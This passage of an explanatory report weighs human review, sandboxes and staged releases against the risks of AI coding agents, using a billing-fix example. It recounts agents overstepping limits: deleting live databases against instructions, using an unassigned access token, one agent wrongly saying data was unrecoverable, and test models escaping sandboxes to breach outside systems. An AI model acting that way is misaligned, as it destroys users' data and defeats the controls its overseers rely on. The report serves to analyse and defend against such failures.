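| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
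| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People at the company were doing more reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

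The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. When the load doubles and only the silent approvals increase, people are probably reading less closely, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no problems.

More bad code did not appear to get through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged.

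If human review had been catching a large number of serious faults, one would expect reverts to go up when the company cut back on it. Several explanations fit the fact that they didn't:

- Human reviewers weren't catching many of the faults that lead to a revert.
- The AI reviewers caught them instead.
- People skipped the safest changes and still reviewed the dangerous ones.
- The faults are in the code, and nobody has found them or traced them to the change responsible.

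He and colleagues can't distinguish between these, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A security hole like the missing access check in the billing program could remain for a year without anyone reverting the change. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse. This is still informative, because someone who thinks every line needs a human reader might have expected a collapse.

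### Bugs and incidents elsewhere

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports worse results. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), it found 9% more bugs per developer in teams that used AI heavily, and it has since reported rising incidents among its customers. Faros benefits when managers worry about what they aren't measuring, but it has data from many companies, while He and colleagues had data from only one.

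The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 report also found that developers in those teams merged 98% more pull requests. Taken at face value, 9% more bugs across 98% more pull requests means about 45% fewer bugs in each one (1.09 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.55). But customers are affected by the total number of bugs. A company that merges three times as many changes, each as likely as before to break something, will have three times as many incidents even though its reviewers are no worse at their jobs.

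A flat revert rate doesn't mean that a company's overall risk is flat. To learn whether review is getting worse, the company would need to count incidents per change as well as in total, and separate the changes that people reviewed from those that nobody did. It would also have to allow for people choosing to review the riskier changes.

### Which changes people leave unreviewed

Some other companies and projects have cut back less on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account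 for much of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time.

Projects seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical open-source project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that did merge changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often makes sense if a bad test can't hurt a customer directly, but a project that reviews a fix and skips its test may accept the fix because the test passed. Reviewers should look at tests like the billing agent's, which is flawed because it stops in February.

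*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had produced together with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A newcomer using an agent is probably the person least able to spot the agent's mistakes, so newcomers' pull requests should get more scrutiny than core members' do.

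The number of comments on agents' work doesn't measure *d* any better than the number of reviews does. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than pull requests from humans, although projects merged agents' work faster on average. More comments could mean that reviewers were paying attention, or that the code had more problems.

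### Planting errors to measure *d*

A company can slip known errors into the work its own people check and count how many they find, rather than rely on results from Anthropic's testers or developers in a laboratory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for approval requests, using proposals that are materially wrong but that the system blocks before they take effect. It also suggests recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they change or reject them. If approval has become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

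To test the billing team, someone could plant a request to change the wrong customer's invoice date. To test code review, someone could restore the old drift error in a copy of a finished change and send the copy to a reviewer who hasn't seen the original. The tester must make sure nobody can merge the copy.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Even 36% is above the 30% needed to justify half an hour's review of the billing fix, so the company would have good reason to keep reviewing. If they caught only five, the time would be better spent on something else, such as a simulated year of invoices.

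Planted errors may also improve attention, because reviewers who expect to find something have a reason to keep looking. But the test can only include mistakes that somebody thought of. A team that plants wrong dates will learn how well its reviewers spot them, and very little about whether the reviewers would notice that the script ignores the billing days agreed with the sales staff.

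## Whether the boundary holds and what passes through it

The sandbox in the billing example lowered *L*, the loss from one dangerous command, from $20,000 to $20. The $20 figure assumed that someone had set up the sandbox correctly and that the agent stayed inside it. It also covered only the run, not any loss after the company takes the 600 lines out of the sandbox and uses them.

Reported incidents fall into four kinds:

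- Nothing separated the agent from live systems.
- A boundary existed, but someone had set it too wide.
- The boundary failed.
- The boundary held, but people then released a faulty or harmful result.

These reports are useful for showing how bad the damage was and what would have limited it. They can't show how often agents do harm, because nobody writes a report when a run goes well.

### Agents that could reach live data

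In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and runs apps for people who may not be programmers. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had a "code and action freeze" in force, but it evidently didn't remove the agent's access to the database. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, and in October Replit (2025) began keeping deleted databases for seven days.

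*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an incident in February 2026, when the programmer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He was working with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

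Terraform keeps a file that lists what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old file over. The agent unpacked the file without his noticing, then said it would be cleaner to have Terraform delete the duplicates. But the old file listed the real platform, so Terraform deleted the platform and its automatic backups.

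Grigorev saw the agent announce this step and let it go ahead because it sounded logical. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment (a copy for testing) when a credential didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database and its backups. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked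 for them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The agent had found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one covered the whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. Deletion requests from programs, however, took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

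| Case | What the agent could reach | What the user relied on | Who recovered the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database | A code freeze | Lemkin |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | The new site and the course platform | Watching the agent | Amazon |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the Railway account | Written instructions | Railway |

All three users got their data back, but each had reason to think for a while that it was gone. PocketOS's founder first heard that Railway couldn't recover the database or its backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Companies that never recover their data may be less willing to write about it, so these three cases are no reason to expect that lost data can be recovered.

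A sandbox with no route to live systems would have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS. It wouldn't have suited Grigorev, because his task was to change live systems. He needed a narrower boundary, such as a separate cloud account for the site he was still building, so that a mistake could destroy only that site.

### Boundaries that someone set too wide

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. An outside company ran the test environments, which were connected to the internet when they should not have been. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*.

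Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Willison (2026) quotes its count of three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Most of those runs may have had a sound boundary or a model that never tried to leave, so this figure doesn't measure how often a sandbox fails. The delay in discovery is more worrying, because the earliest incident happened in April and Anthropic discovered it in July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem prompted the search. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it saw signs of internet access and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

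A programmer could make the same mistake with the billing agent by telling it that it was using a test database when the configuration file pointed to the live one. The agent would then have good reason to run its script without hesitation.

Small exceptions can also weaken a sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that Claude Code's sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". By default, commands inside it inherit any passwords stored in the programmer's environment settings. Allowing access to a site as broad as GitHub can let data out. A company can stop its developers from approving more sites, but not from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

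Even a correctly configured sandbox may not protect other computers. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid credential for an online service can still misuse that service. PocketOS could have lost the database even with its agent in an excellent sandbox on the laptop, if the sandbox had contained the token and allowed a connection to Railway.

### A boundary that failed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during hacking tests. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

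Hugging Face caught the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before anyone had said whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. The behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better containment would therefore have been only part of the answer, because the agents should not have been trying to escape.

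OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says it has also taken measures to stop agents from organising complex cyberattacks on their own.

### How much a billing agent resembles these test agents

The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests had tasks that called for breaking into computers, which is very different from fixing an invoice date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI's models also had fewer safeguards than a product would, and that the main model was a prototype the company never intended to release. An office agent has much less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox, and none of the three data losses above involved an agent breaking out of one.

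The difference in ability may be smaller, because OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Ordinary agents also show a milder form of the same behaviour. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

For the billing agent, then, a mistake in the sandbox's settings is probably a bigger risk than an escape. The earlier calculation can include both. The agent runs 200 commands, each with a 0.001 chance of being dangerous. If the sandbox fails to contain a dangerous command with probability *q*, the expected loss is

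200 × 0.001 × [(1 − *q*) × $20 + *q* × $20,000]

| Chance that the sandbox fails to contain a dangerous command (*q*) | Expected loss over 200 commands |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $4 |
| 1% | $44 |
| 10% | $404 |
| 100% (no sandbox) | $4,000 |

A sandbox that fails one time in ten is still much better than asking a user to approve each command, which caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones and left an expected loss of $3,456. If the programmer spends half an hour checking the sandbox's settings and testing whether the agent can reach the live database, and this lowers the failure rate *q* from 10% to 1%, it cuts the expected loss by $360 and costs $30 of the programmer's time. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *q* for office agents.

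### Bad results that people released

The clearest reports of AI-written changes causing outages concern Amazon, and Amazon disputes them. In March 2026 the company held a meeting about a series of failures on its website and app. Internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to news reports that Nolan (2026) summarises in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and AI didn't cause it. The company says its systems let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

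Outsiders can't tell who is right, but on either account a change got through Amazon's checks and did more damage than a single change should be able to do.

Nolan also quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Loker said an AI assistant had written code for his company that looked valid but rested on a wrong assumption about the company's systems. He thinks the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the live database.

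### Accepted code gains new powers

While the agent is working, its code has the same limited access as the agent. Once the code leaves the sandbox, other systems run it with access of their own. In a typical company, the billing fix would go through these stages:

| Stage | What runs the code | What the code might reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the agent's work | The sandbox | A test database of invented customers |
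| Tests on the pull request | An automated test server | Passwords for test services, perhaps others |
| Build | A build server | The credentials for publishing new versions |
| Deployment | The company's live servers | Real customers, invoices and email |

The test server may run the agent's code as soon as the agent opens a pull request, before anyone has reviewed it. If the server holds a valuable password, the code could copy it even if a reviewer later rejects the change.

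Some files matter more because they control what these servers do. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists installation scripts, build files and the files that configure automated tests and deployment. These files run automatically, often with more access than the program itself. An agent asked to fix an invoice date might edit one of them to get its tests working, and a reviewer who is thinking about dates may not notice. OWASP recommends that a named person approve any change to these files. Reading the agent's summary isn't enough. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which misleading descriptions led AI reviewers to approve malicious changes.

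Successful deployment is also weak evidence that a configuration is secure. In another study that Jha and colleagues cite, more than 90% of the server and network configurations that models wrote could be deployed, but fewer than 10% met the security requirements.

OWASP's advice goes well beyond these files. OWASP tells companies to have a person review and approve all AI-generated code before deploying it. It offers no measurements to support this rule, and a review that missed most faults would still satisfy the rule.

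### What still limits the damage after release

A company can release the billing fix to a few customers before everyone else. This staged release lowers *L* because an error reaches fewer people before somebody notices it. But the first group has to include customers the error would affect, and the company has to wait long enough for somebody to notice it.

Suppose the company has 3,000 customers and gives 30 of them the new version in early April. Until the following February, only customers who joined on the 31st can get a wrong date. If people join evenly through the year, that is about one customer in 52, so there is a 56% chance that a random group of 30 contains none of them ((358/365)³⁰ ≈ 0.56). Any in the group correctly get an invoice on 30 April, but their next one goes out on 30 May, a day early. A company that watched 30 random customers for two weeks would see nothing wrong.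 It would do better to put every customer who joined on the 31st in the first group and keep watching until June.

Narrow credentials limit what a bad release can touch. The billing script needs to change one column of the customer database, so it can run under an account that can't delete customers or read their invoices. Railway's project tokens limit access in the same way, but Abdelwahab admits that the company's website made it easy to create a token with far more access than the work required.

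Monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, if it checks for the right thing and someone responds. OpenAI had warning signs and didn't act on them in time. For the billing program, an automatic check could compare each invoice date with the customer's signup date and send an alert when they don't match.

Rollback means going back to the earlier version. This is often quick for code, but restoring the old billing program doesn't restore dates that the new one has overwritten, so data needs a separate recovery method. After his accident, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on settings that block deletion until someone disables them.

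How long a company can wait before rolling back matters too. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, which would probably have saved PocketOS a lot of trouble. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives an agent's deletion of a live database as the reason for the change. If the billing script wipes out a date that a customer had agreed with the sales staff, the customer may not notice until the next invoice, up to a month later. By then both Railway's 48 hours and Replit's seven days would have passed, and neither necessarily covers data that a script has overwritten rather than deleted. The script should save each customer's old date before changing it. This takes a few lines of code and makes the database easy to correct, though it can't undo emails the customer has already received.

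### What a person still has to check in the billing fix

With these protections in place, some of the remaining losses are small enough to leave to software, and others aren't:

| Possible loss | What limits it without a person | What a person should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices drift to the 28th | A simulated year, then a staged release | Whether the simulated dates are what the company wants |
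| The script wipes out agreed billing days | Saved copies of the old dates | Which customers have agreements, before the script runs |
| Customers can open one another's invoices | Very little | Every change to who can see what |
| The test server leaks a password | Narrow credentials | Every change to build and deployment files, before the tests run |
| The code calculates the date in two places | Nothing, but the harm comes slowly | Possibly nothing yet |

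A full review of the date code is harder to justify in the case shown in the first row. When the possible loss was $2,000, half an hour of review cost $30 and was worth $50. If a well-chosen first group limits the loss to $200, the same $30 review is worth only $5, unless the company also wants someone to understand the code.

A staged release barely helps if the agent removed the access check. If a tenth of customers get the new version, that tenth can open everybody's invoices. Customers who see someone else's invoice may not report it, and rolling back the code won't undo the leak. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent removed the check, and a leak would cost $50,000. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the problem in ten minutes, looking for it costs $10 and saves an expected $250.

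The best check for the script is probably a trial run that lists each customer's old and new dates without saving anything. If the script works, it should change dates only for customers who joined on the 31st, about 58 of the 3,000. If it shows changes for 90, someone can look up the other 32, and the sales staff may recognise them as customers with special agreements. A special agreement with one of the 58 wouldn't stand out, so someone should ask the sales staff about those too. The person checking doesn't have to read the script but does need to know whom to ask, and must finish before the script runs on the live database.
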